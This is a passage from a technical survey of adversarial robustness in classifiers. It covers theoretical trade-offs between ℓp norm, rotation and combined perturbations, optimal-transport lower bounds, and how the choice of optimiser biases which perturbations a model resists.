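| Classifier | Clean | Weak features shifted (r∞) | x₀ reversed (r₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₀) | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Most accurate on clean inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% |

The 5% in the first row overstates the accuracy of sign(x₀) under the strongest attack. It assumes the attacker reverses x₀ on every example, which corrects the examples where x₀ was wrong. An attacker who leaves those examples alone reduces the accuracy to zero.

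Resisting both attacks at once is impossible, but either is easy to resist alone. Using x₀ gives 95% accuracy against every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.04, and using the weak features gives 97.6% against every ℓ1 perturbation of size 2.

### Which pairs of norms conflict

Reversing x₀ costs 2 in every norm, because only one coordinate changes. Shifting all d weak features by 2η has an ℓp cost of

2η · d^(1/p) = 2α · d^(1/p − 1/2).

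For p below 2, the perturbation size needed to shift all the weak features grows with d, so these features become safer as their number rises. For p above 2, it shrinks, and eventually a tiny perturbation is enough. With α = 2 and d = 10,000, the required sizes are as follows.

| Norm | Cost of shifting the weak features | Cost of reversing x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 400 | 2 |
| ℓ4/3 | 40 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 2 |
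| ℓ4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.04 | 2 |

Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to dual pairs ℓp and ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is below 2. The ℓp attacker has a radius of 2 and reverses x₀, the ℓq attacker has a radius just large enough to shift the weak features, and the same proof applies. For ℓ4/3 and ℓ4, the radii are 2 and 0.4.

The proof doesn't use duality, however, so any ℓp norm with p < 2 conflicts in this way with any ℓq norm with q > 2 when d is large. Even ℓ2 can conflict with ℓ∞ if the weak features are informative enough. With α = 4, a classifier that sums the weak features is right 97.7% of the time under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, and one that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.08, but no classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

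Before this theorem, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, had described the conflict between dual norms for linear classifiers. They start from the result of Xu and colleagues, by which a penalty on ‖w‖∞ protects against ℓ1 attacks and a penalty on ‖w‖₁ against ℓ∞ attacks. They measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights by

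E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

which runs from 1/d, when a single feature has all the weight, to 1, when all weights have equal size. At equal radii, an ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear classifier's margin dE times as far as an ℓ1 attack does.

Demontis and colleagues tested several penalties on a spam filter that checks for 200 words and on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts 114 keywords. Attackers in both settings want to change few features, so the natural attack is sparse. The classifier with the ‖w‖∞ penalty lost performance most slowly as the number of changes rose. They did not try ℓ∞ attacks, so these experiments support only one side of the trade-off. They also proposed a compromise penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞ with ρ between 0 and 1, mainly to keep some weights at zero and save memory.

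A linear classifier must give each feature one fixed weight, so a more flexible classifier might avoid a conflict that a linear one cannot. This flexibility does not help at the radii in the theorem above, but it does at other radii.

### How the conflict depends on the radii

Tramèr and Boneh also study a case with a smaller ℓ∞ radius, 1.5η instead of 2η, and a larger ℓ1 radius, 3 instead of 2. They take α = 2 and p₀ = 97.7%. No linear classifier beats guessing against the union of these sets, but the non-linear rule

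sign( 3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·Σxᵢ )

has a union error below 35% when d = 10,000. The weighted sum of the weak features has mean 4y and standard deviation 2. The ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 6, but x₀ still adds 3 in the right direction. The ℓ1 attack turns that 3 into −3 and has almost no effect on the sum. In both cases the rule gives the right answer if the sum, measured in the direction of the correct label, started out above roughly 3. Taking the sign of x₀ makes the difference, because it caps the damage that any change to x₀ can do.

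The theorem is even more sensitive to the ℓ1 radius. In the original model x₀ is always exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier can detect tampering. Consider a classifier that uses x₀ when it lies within 0.04 of +1 or −1, and otherwise uses the weak features. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.04 cannot move x₀ out of its range. An ℓ1 attack of radius 1.95 can move x₀ out of its range but not into the other one, and it barely affects the sum of the weak features. For α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, this classifier is right on about 93% of inputs against the union of the two sets. If the ℓ1 radius is raised from 1.95 to 2, no classifier can beat guessing.

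That cliff arises only because the feature takes just two values. In another theorem, Tramèr and Boneh assume that x₀ is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, and the conflict then fades gradually. If both radii shrink to a fraction s of their values in the theorem, the paired distributions in the proof no longer coincide. They are two distinct Gaussians, which the best rule can tell apart with probability Φ(√2·α(1 − s)). No classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks can exceed this probability. The table gives this limit for α = 2 and d = 10,000, along with the union accuracy of the linear classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs.

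| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ1 radius | Limit on average accuracy | Union accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 50% | 47.7% |
| 0.03 | 1.5 | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 98.3% | 98.2% |

Halving the radii therefore removes most of the conflict, and an ordinary linear classifier does almost as well as any rule could. In this model, total conflict requires perturbations about as large as the distance between the class means, which is 2 in the strong feature and 2η in each weak one.

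The same tendency holds more generally. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a result for two-class problems with no restriction on the form of the classifier. For an attacker limited to radius ε in any norm, the boundary of a robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε of the boundary of the most accurate classifier on clean data, or of order ε if that boundary is regular enough. The robust boundaries for two different norms must therefore approach each other as both radii shrink. The rate alone does not determine how small the radii must be for the boundaries to be close on images with thousands of dimensions.

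### Two spheres, and a conflict that is avoidable

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, use a different construction to argue that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness conflict. They take the two classes to be concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii r₁ < r₂, and for each norm consider the boundary whose points are equally far from both spheres. In ℓ2 this boundary is a third sphere halfway between them.

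The ℓ∞ boundary has a less obvious shape. Place a cube on top of the inner sphere, so that the centre of its bottom face touches the sphere at the pole, and enlarge it until its upper corners reach the outer sphere. Its centre is then equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞, so it lies on the boundary. If Δ is half the cube's side, the corners satisfy

(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂².

The d − 1 sideways coordinates together put the corners far out, so Δ must be of order 1/√d. The centre of the cube is Δ directly above the pole, so its ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere is also Δ. For radii 1 and 2 in 10,000 dimensions, Δ is 0.017, whereas every point on the halfway sphere is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the inner sphere.

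Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. Their example does not support this if we judge a boundary, as they do, by its smallest distance to any data point. Along the diagonal direction (1, …, 1), the gap between the spheres has ℓ2 length 1 but changes each coordinate by only 1/√d, or 0.01. Every boundary must cross this gap, so it comes within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.005 of some data point. The halfway sphere reaches this limit, because points 0.5 apart in ℓ2 are at least 0.5/√d = 0.005 apart in ℓ∞. It is therefore optimal in both norms. The ℓ∞ boundary loses nearly all of the ℓ2 robustness without increasing the smallest ℓ∞ distance.

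Training only for ℓ∞ robustness may still miss the halfway sphere, because nothing in that objective favors it. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on the spheres with a loss designed for ℓ∞ robustness, the networks became less robust to ℓ2 attacks as the dimension grew.

An argument from volume has a similar gap. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) compares ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of equal volume and proves that the share of their volume that overlaps falls exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, the paper's bound puts this share below one part in 10¹². Robustness throughout one ball therefore guarantees almost nothing about the other, but a classifier can still be robust in both if the classes are far enough apart for one boundary to avoid both balls. The paper's own ℓ∞-trained network classified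 37% of images correctly under an ℓ2 attack that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%.

### Whether the label survives

The theorem counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label y. In the data model, that label is correct by definition, because the label comes first and the features are generated from it. But people label a photograph by looking at it. The proof depends on perturbed examples from the two classes looking exactly alike, and nobody could look at two identical examples and give each its original label.

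If people label every image correctly and no perturbation in either set changes their answer, then the rule they follow is a classifier with zero union error, and the two sets cannot be mutually exclusive. So when perturbations preserve the label, any conflict between norms must come from limits on what a network can represent or learn.

We can judge which perturbation in the theorem comes closer to preserving the label by using an ideal observer, the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs. With α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, this classifier still gives the original label on 90.2% of examples after x₀ is reversed, but on only 9.8% after the ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the weak features. By this standard, the ℓ∞ perturbation usually changes the label, although it moves no feature by more than 4% of the weak features' standard deviation.

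For images, the answer depends on what x₀ represents. If it represents what defines the class, reversing it changes the correct label, and a classifier should change its prediction too. If it only correlates with the class, reversing it doesn't change the label, but the content that defines the class must still be visible elsewhere in the image. The data model contains no such content, only features that correlate with the label.

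Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that perturbations within common norm bounds can change what people see. They altered a small number of pixels in each of 100 MNIST digits, and in 55 cases at least 70% of human judges agreed on a new digit. The changes in those cases affected about 26 pixels on average. A change to 26 pixels can have an ℓ1 size of up to 26, well above the radius of 10 that Tramèr and Boneh use on MNIST. When Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 by hand, the judges gave 88% of the images a new label. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate at that radius, but it agreed with the judges on only 12% of the handmade images because its robustness kept its predictions the same when the digit changed.

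Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, build the requirement into the linear theory. If the true label depends on a score w⋆·x, they call a perturbation δ consistent when it leaves that score unchanged, so that w⋆·δ = 0. An attacker limited to consistent perturbations can lower the margin of a model with weights w by at most

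ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw⋆‖*,

where ν is any number. This replaces the usual ε‖w‖*. If w points in the same direction as w⋆, the minimum is zero, and the model has no consistent adversarial examples in any norm. Conflict between norms can then arise only from the part of w that the model has learned wrongly.

Even small errors in a model's weights can leave it vulnerable, however. Vilucchio and colleagues study models whose weights differ from w⋆ by random errors and whose inputs keep a fixed overall length. Unless the alignment is perfect, the probability that a consistent attack of fixed radius exists approaches 1 as the dimension grows, for any attack norm except ℓ1. A consistent attack must preserve the score, not just its sign, so the models may be more vulnerable to attacks that only have to preserve the label.

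### Lower bounds for any distribution

The pairing argument behind the theorem works for any data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, pair examples of one class with examples of the other. If an attacker can turn both members of a pair into the same input, every classifier is wrong on at least one of them. A pair costs 0 if this is possible and 1 if it is not. Let C be the lowest average cost that any way of pairing the two classes can achieve. For equally frequent classes, the lowest adversarial error of any classifier is exactly

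½(1 − C).

The formula allows almost any perturbation set, including a union of norm balls, so it also gives the lowest possible union error. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, we can pair each example with the one obtained by flipping the sign of x₀ and shifting the weak features by 2η towards the other class. An ℓ∞ attack on one and an ℓ1 attack on the other can then produce the same input. Every pair therefore has cost 0, so C = 0 and the lowest union error is ½.

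Robustness to a union of perturbation sets is therefore harder to achieve than robustness to each set alone, because the attacker can use one norm on one example and a different norm on its partner. If the difference between two images splits into a sparse part and a small dense part, the attacker may be able to turn both into the same image, even when neither attack alone could.

On CIFAR-10, attacks at the usual radii can rarely make two images of different classes identical. If one image changes by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ and the other by at most 12 in ℓ1, they can become identical only if they originally differ by no more than about 9/255 per value on average. With ℓ∞ attacks on both images, the limit is 16/255. Photographs of different objects normally differ by far more. The distances between images therefore allow a classifier to resist both attacks, although such a classifier may be very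 hard to learn from 50,000 training images.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed their bound for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks separately on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. The gap between the errors of robustly trained networks and the lowest possible error widened as the attack radius grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. They treated the available images as the whole distribution, so a larger collection could contain closer pairs of images and raise the bound.

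*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also derives bounds from optimal transport. These bounds depend on the geometry of the two classes, whereas earlier work had derived adversarial vulnerability from a classifier's errors on ordinary test data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this approach to more than two classes and to losses other than the error rate.

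### From one distribution to images

Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that their theorem applies to photographs. They point out that distributions like the one in their theorem are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that networks learn superficial statistics of images, and that these statistics share some properties with the theoretical model. If so, a network could face the conflict even though the task does not force it, because each feature it has learned is robust to only one kind of attack.

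*TaFD* (2026) extends the idea to perturbations that are not norm balls by comparing ℓp attacks with changes of colour. It treats the network as locally linear. Robustness to ℓp attacks needs a gradient with a small dual norm that still keeps a required margin. Robustness to colour changes needs a gradient perpendicular to every direction in which colours can change. Assuming the smallest gradient that keeps the margin responds to colour, the second condition rules it out, so the dual norm must rise and ℓp robustness must fall. The size of this tradeoff depends on how much of that gradient lies along colour directions.

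Measurements on trained networks are compatible with such conflicts but cannot show that they are unavoidable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares 30 defences over ranges of radii and finds that a high rank in one norm does not imply a high rank in another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* adopts the term "mutually exclusive perturbations" and records how training against each of 21 attacks changes robustness to the others. The changes add up to a net loss of 0.355. But the starting network was already ℓ∞-robust, and even the gain from training against a pixel attack was negative, possibly because the starting weights were far from a stable region. A negative total can therefore reflect the starting point and the training procedure as well as the data.

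## Do rotations and combined perturbations make the conflict worse?

An ℓ1 attacker needs a budget of 2 to reverse the strong feature x₀. A rotation or a small shift can do nearly as much damage by moving x₀ to another place in the image, without changing any feature's value. Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to these movements conflicts with ℓ∞ robustness almost as completely as ℓ1 robustness does. They also consider an attacker who combines two kinds of perturbation on the same image.

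### Hiding the strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features of their data model in a two-dimensional grid, like pixels. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference. A rotation or shift can therefore do harm only by moving x₀. They measure the strength of these perturbations by N, the number of positions that x₀ can reach. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

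They use the version of the model in which x₀ is normally distributed around y, because an exact +1 or −1 would stand out in any position. A value near +1 or −1 does not stand out among the weak features, which have a standard deviation of 1.

A classifier can resist rotation by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η reverses those. A classifier that relies on x₀ withstands the ℓ∞ attack but fails when a rotation puts a weak feature in its place. If S_RT is the set of rotations and shifts, every classifier f satisfies

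½R(f; S∞) + ½R(f; S_RT) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N),

where O(1/√N) stands for a term no larger than a constant divided by √N.

The proof of the ℓ1 theorem paired examples of opposite classes that look alike after an attack. The same pairing works here if a rotation can make x₀ appear to come from the wrong class, which it does in two steps:

1. The attacker swaps x₀ with the feature at a random one of the N positions. One unusual value among N shifts their overall statistics by a fixed amount, while random variation in those statistics grows like √N. The shuffled features therefore look almost like N weak features, whichever class x₀ came from.
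2. Because the two classes of x₀ are now nearly indistinguishable, the attacker can undo the shuffle as if x₀ had come from the wrong class. This moves a value typical of that class into x₀'s old place.

After both steps, x₀ is still in one of its N permitted positions. The accuracies under the two attacks sum to at most 1 + O(1/√N). The last line of the printed proof mistakenly has a minus sign instead of the plus sign.

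Tramèr and Boneh also calculate the errors for a case with α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features. A classifier that uses the sign of x₀ has an error of at most 8% under the ℓ∞ attack, and one that sums the features in positions x₀ can't be moved to has an error of at most 5% under rotations and shifts. But they estimate numerically that no single classifier can have an average error across the two attacks below about 42.5%. That is 7.5 points better than guessing, and this margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues allow shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction, which gives 2,401 positions and would raise this minimum average error to about 49%.

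Photographs contain clues that this model leaves out. Rotating a photograph moves neighbouring pixels together, so a displaced part of an object often remains recognisable from its surroundings. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which the usual attack fills with black. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a classifier could check for these black pixels and send rotated CIFAR-10 images to a rotation-trained network and the rest to an ℓ∞-trained one. Based on their results, this pair would average about 77% accuracy over the two attacks. A single network trained on both attacks reached 73.0%, so at least part of its lost accuracy was avoidable.

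### Random rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study rotations chosen at random instead of by an attacker. In their data model, x₀ sits at the centre of the image, so rotations don't move it. The weak features have means of +2y/√d or −2y/√d in a fixed pattern of signs, and a rotation shifts this pattern around. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so a shifted pattern differs from the original in at least three-eighths of its positions.

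A classifier tuned to the original pattern can therefore fail on rotated data. When x₀ carries almost no information, the best classifier for unrotated inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate on rotated ones. (The proof understates the variance of the rotated score. Correcting it lowers the second figure to about 69%.)

Let a be a classifier's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/√d, s its accuracy under random rotation, and p₀ the probability that x₀ matches the label. The main theorem is equivalent to

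a + s · (1 − p₀)/p₀ ≤ 1.

For p₀ = 0.95 this becomes a + s/19 ≤ 1, which is a weak constraint. The sign of x₀ alone is 95% accurate on both tests, because neither rotation nor the ℓ∞ attack affects it. Kamath and colleagues prove the theorem in the paper's supplementary material by applying the accuracy bound of Tsipras and colleagues to each rotated version of the data. The same pairing argument gives s + a/19 ≤ 1, which matters more when accuracy under rotation is above 95%. For example, a classifier that is 99% accurate under rotation can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

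The model cannot explain why ℓ∞ training would harm robustness to rotation. A rotation changes the mean of each weak feature by at most 4/√d, which equals the ℓ∞ radius, so an ℓ∞ attacker can reproduce the effect of any rotation. Accuracy under rotation is therefore never lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorem and the gradual trade-off they observe in networks.

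In their experiments, networks trained on wider ranges of rotation changed their predictions more often under ℓ∞ attack, and networks trained against larger ℓ∞ attacks changed them more often under rotation. The table gives accuracy for one CIFAR-10 architecture, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
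| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Random rotations, then both, gradually harder | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point, but it lowered clean accuracy by almost 13. The larger losses came when one network was trained for both perturbations. Adversarial training on rotated images gave lower accuracy in both tests than training for each alone, and clean accuracy dropped to 54.6%, so the whole task was harder for the network. The last row shows the method that Kamath and colleagues propose, which increases the rotations and the attack radius in stages. It improved all three figures compared with the row above, so the compromise in that row was not inevitable with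 this data.

### Local distortions

Some spatial changes do not conflict with ℓ∞ robustness. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) compares attacks that rotate, shift or stretch the whole image with "flow" attacks, which displace each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training lowered average accuracy under whole-image attacks from 57.3% to 18.9% but raised it under flow attacks from 9.3% to 72.3%. Accuracy changed in the same directions on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs.

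The exact figures for whole-image attacks are uncertain because Sun and colleagues search for the worst transformation by following gradients, and Engstrom and colleagues found many more errors by trying a grid of rotations and shifts instead. Sun and colleagues argue that their combined attack, which uses both kinds of movement, is easier to optimise.

The researchers explain the difference by mapping which pixels most affect each network's output. Networks trained against ℓ∞ or flow attacks depend mainly on pixels near the outlines of objects, while networks trained against rotation are sensitive to pixels spread more widely. Sun and colleagues therefore call the trade-off with rotation fundamental. But the maps describe what particular networks learned and do not rule out a network that resists both kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh's model cannot represent the distinction because its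 neighbouring features are independent, whereas nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

### Mixing norm-bounded perturbations

Against a linear classifier, an attacker with several perturbation sets uses whichever has the largest penalty, its radius times the dual norm of w. With an ℓ∞ set and an ℓ1 set, the worst margin is therefore

y(w·x + b) − max( ε∞‖w‖₁, ε₁‖w‖∞ ).

The penalty does not depend on the image x, so the same perturbation set is the most damaging for every image. A linear classifier's union error therefore equals its error against that set.

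If a weight vector w has ℓ2 norm 1 and is spread evenly over k pixel values, ‖w‖₁ is √k and ‖w‖∞ is 1/√k. The table gives the penalties at the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 12 for ℓ1 perturbations, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Pixel values used | ℓ∞ penalty | ℓ1 penalty | Union penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 12 | 12 |
| 383 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.22 | 1.74 |

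No other weights of the same length have a smaller union penalty than those in the middle row, because ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ implies that the penalty is at least √(ε∞ε₁) · ‖w‖₂, which is 0.61 here. The penalty for resisting both attacks is therefore larger than for resisting either alone, but far smaller than the penalty that a classifier specialised for one attack incurs under the other.

Tramèr and Boneh next consider an "affine" attacker, who adds two kinds of perturbation together, using a share β of one radius and 1 − β of the other. Suppose the full perturbations r₁ and r₂ lower a linear classifier's margin by m₁ and m₂. The mixture then lowers it by βm₁ + (1 − β)m₂. This weighted average cannot exceed the larger of m₁ and m₂, so mixing ℓp perturbations is no more effective against a linear classifier than using the stronger one alone. The same holds for a network that is linear throughout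 both perturbation sets around each image.

However, mixing can defeat a non-linear classifier, including the rule that kept its union error below 35% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η and an ℓ1 radius of 3. The affine attacker can use two-thirds of the ℓ∞ radius to shift every weak feature's mean to zero and one-third of the ℓ1 radius to set x₀ to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

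### Mixing noise with rotation

Splitting the budget between ℓ∞ noise and rotation helps the attacker even against a linear classifier. With a share β of the rotation budget, x₀ can reach βN positions instead of N. But the damage from rotation does not shrink in proportion, because the most harmful position may be close enough to reach with a small share of the budget.

To prove this, Tramèr and Boneh construct an example with a margin of 1.1 units, where one unit is the most that the full ℓ∞ attack can remove. The most harmful rotation swaps x₀ with its neighbour and also removes one unit, so either attack alone leaves a margin of 0.1. With N = 49, the swap uses only 2/49 of the rotation budget. That leaves 47/49 of the noise budget, which removes a further 0.96 units. The margin falls to −0.86 and the classifier makes an error.

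The theorem covers linear classifiers that give x₀ the largest weight and all other features smaller positive weights. It shows that mixing raises the error of any such classifier when N is greater than 2, but it doesn't give the size of the increase. To measure the effect in networks, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of two attacks was worse for each image, then tested them on 1,000 images against both the union and the affine attacker.

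| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy, union | Accuracy, affine |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Here "rotation" includes shifts of up to three pixels. Mixing it with ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy by 21.2 points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10, while mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it by only 3.1. These results agree with the linear analysis if the network is close to linear around each image. Tramèr and Boneh did not test mixtures of ℓp attacks on MNIST, where gradient masking made the results unreliable.

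### Both perturbations at full strength

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let the attacker apply the full rotation and then the full ℓ∞ perturbation, instead of splitting a budget between them. They argue that the affine rule limits the attacker without good reason, since a rotated image looks the same to a person before and after faint noise is added.

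If two norm-bounded perturbations are applied together, a linear classifier's penalty would be the sum ε∞‖w‖₁ + ε₁‖w‖∞, at most twice the union penalty. Rowe and colleagues prove that with rotation, under certain conditions, no linear classifier without a constant term beats guessing. They use an ℓ∞ radius of 2η and the original data model, in which x₀ is exactly +1 or −1.

A short argument shows why. Let v be the smallest absolute weight on any of the N positions that x₀ can reach. The attacker moves x₀ there and shifts every feature by 2η in the harmful direction. Now x₀ adds at most v(1 − 2η) to the average margin. The other N − 1 features within reach favour the wrong class and have weights of at least v, so they subtract at least vη(N − 1). The average margin is therefore at most

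v · (1 − η(N + 1)),

which is zero or negative once N + 1 ≥ 1/η. The remaining noise is symmetric, so accuracy cannot exceed 50%. With 784 weak features and α = 2, this takes only 13 positions, fewer than the 25 that shifts of two pixels provide.

Rowe and colleagues state the theorem for N = d/8, η ≥ 1/√d and d ≥ 24, but the last threshold should be about 47 because their algebra contains a sign error. The theorem does not cover non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh's limit does, in their version of the model, and it also applies to combined perturbations because an attacker who can combine both can use either one alone.

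The experiments used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises both errors on clean images and changes in a network's output under attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.031, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

| Attack used in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Rotation and shift | Union | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
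| Worse of ℓ∞ and rotation | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both together | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice of ℓ∞, rotation or both | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The second network lost little ℓ∞ accuracy when it was also trained to resist rotation, and its union accuracy was almost as high as its ℓ∞ accuracy. The combined attack, however, reduced its accuracy from 49.9% to 14.3%. Some drop is unavoidable, because the combined attacker has more options than the union attacker. But the last network had nearly the same union accuracy and withstood the combined attack more than twice as often, so most of the errors the second network made only under the combined attack were avoidable.

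The last network also did better under the combined attack than the network trained only on that attack. This may be partly because the attack used in training picks the most damaging of ten random rotations before adding ℓ∞ noise, so it might miss a rotation that would do more damage once the noise is added. On MNIST, which network did better depended on the size of the penalty on output changes used in training. The network trained only on combined attacks was ahead with the smallest penalty, at 55.6% against 49.5%, and behind with the largest, at 58.2% against 61.7%.

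## How do the optimiser and the amount of data decide which perturbations a model resists?

When a linear model has more features than training examples, many different boundaries usually classify every example correctly. Which one ordinary training finds depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Two optimisers can fit the same data perfectly, without adversarial training, and still produce models that are robust to perturbations measured in different norms. The data do not force a conflict that arises this way, so another optimiser or more examples can remove it.

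### Three optimisers and three norms

By the dual-norm formula with b = 0, the distance from example i to the boundary in the attacker's norm is

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖*.

The most robust linear classifier on a training set maximises the smallest distance from any training point to the decision boundary, measured in the perturbation's norm. If we scale w so that the smallest margin is 1, that distance is 1/‖w‖*, so the most robust classifier has the smallest dual norm ‖w‖* among those whose margins are all at least 1.

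*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines this fact with an existing theorem on steepest descent. Steepest descent measures steps in a chosen norm and, among all steps of a given size, takes the one that lowers the loss fastest.

- In ℓ2 this is gradient descent, which moves along the gradient.
- In ℓ1 it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.
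- In ℓ∞ it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

On separable data with the exponential loss L = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)), steepest descent tends to the direction that maximises the ratio of the smallest margin to ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm that defines the optimiser's steps. The model ends up resisting perturbations measured in the dual of that norm. Gradient descent therefore favours ℓ2 robustness, coordinate descent favours ℓ∞ robustness, and sign descent favours ℓ1 robustness.

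*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof for infinitely small steps. Let γ be the largest value the smallest margin can take when ‖w‖ = 1. Moving along the w that achieves γ raises every margin, and therefore log(1/L), at a rate of at least γ. Steepest descent raises log(1/L) at least as fast per unit of distance travelled. The smallest margin is never below log(1/L), because no single term of L exceeds the total. As the weights grow, the ratio of the smallest margin to ‖w‖ must therefore approach γ.

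The 100-dimensional example from earlier shows the size of the effect. Without noise, every training input is θ or −θ, where θ has a first entry of 2 and 99 other entries of 2/11. Starting from zero, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, gradient descent moves the weights along θ, and sign descent keeps all the weights equal. The table gives the distance from the training examples to each method's decision boundary.

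| Optimiser | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | 0.36 | 2.70 | 3.64 |
| Sign descent | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

Coordinate descent and sign descent produce the same weights that adversarial training against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, respectively, produced in the noisy version of this example.

Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic separable data. Each optimiser found the most robust classifier for its own attack norm, and the differences grew with the ratio of features to examples. A very weak explicit penalty on the matching norm of w worked equally well. Adversarial training found the same classifier only when its radius was the largest the data allowed, a value users would normally have to search for. These guarantees cover only perturbations of the training examples, so they do not ensure robustness on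 new inputs.

### How the architecture changes the norm

Two models can compute the same linear functions and still respond differently to gradient descent. If a model stores each weight c as a product ab, the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is |c|. Gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm for the numbers it adjusts, here a and b, which amounts to favouring a small ℓ1 norm for the products.

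Tsilivis and colleagues apply this idea to a diagonal linear network, which writes each feature's weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v². Gradient descent on u and v favours small ‖w‖₁, as coordinate descent does on an ordinary linear model. (They prove that it reaches a stationary point of the ℓ1 problem, and conjecture that this is the minimum.)

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and convolving two signals multiplies their Fourier coefficients. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, the products are therefore between the Fourier coefficients of the two layers' weights, so gradient descent favours a small sum of absolute Fourier coefficients in the overall weights. Faghri and colleagues conclude that such a network becomes maximally robust, on its training set, to perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient stays below a limit, which they call Fourier-ℓ∞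 perturbations.

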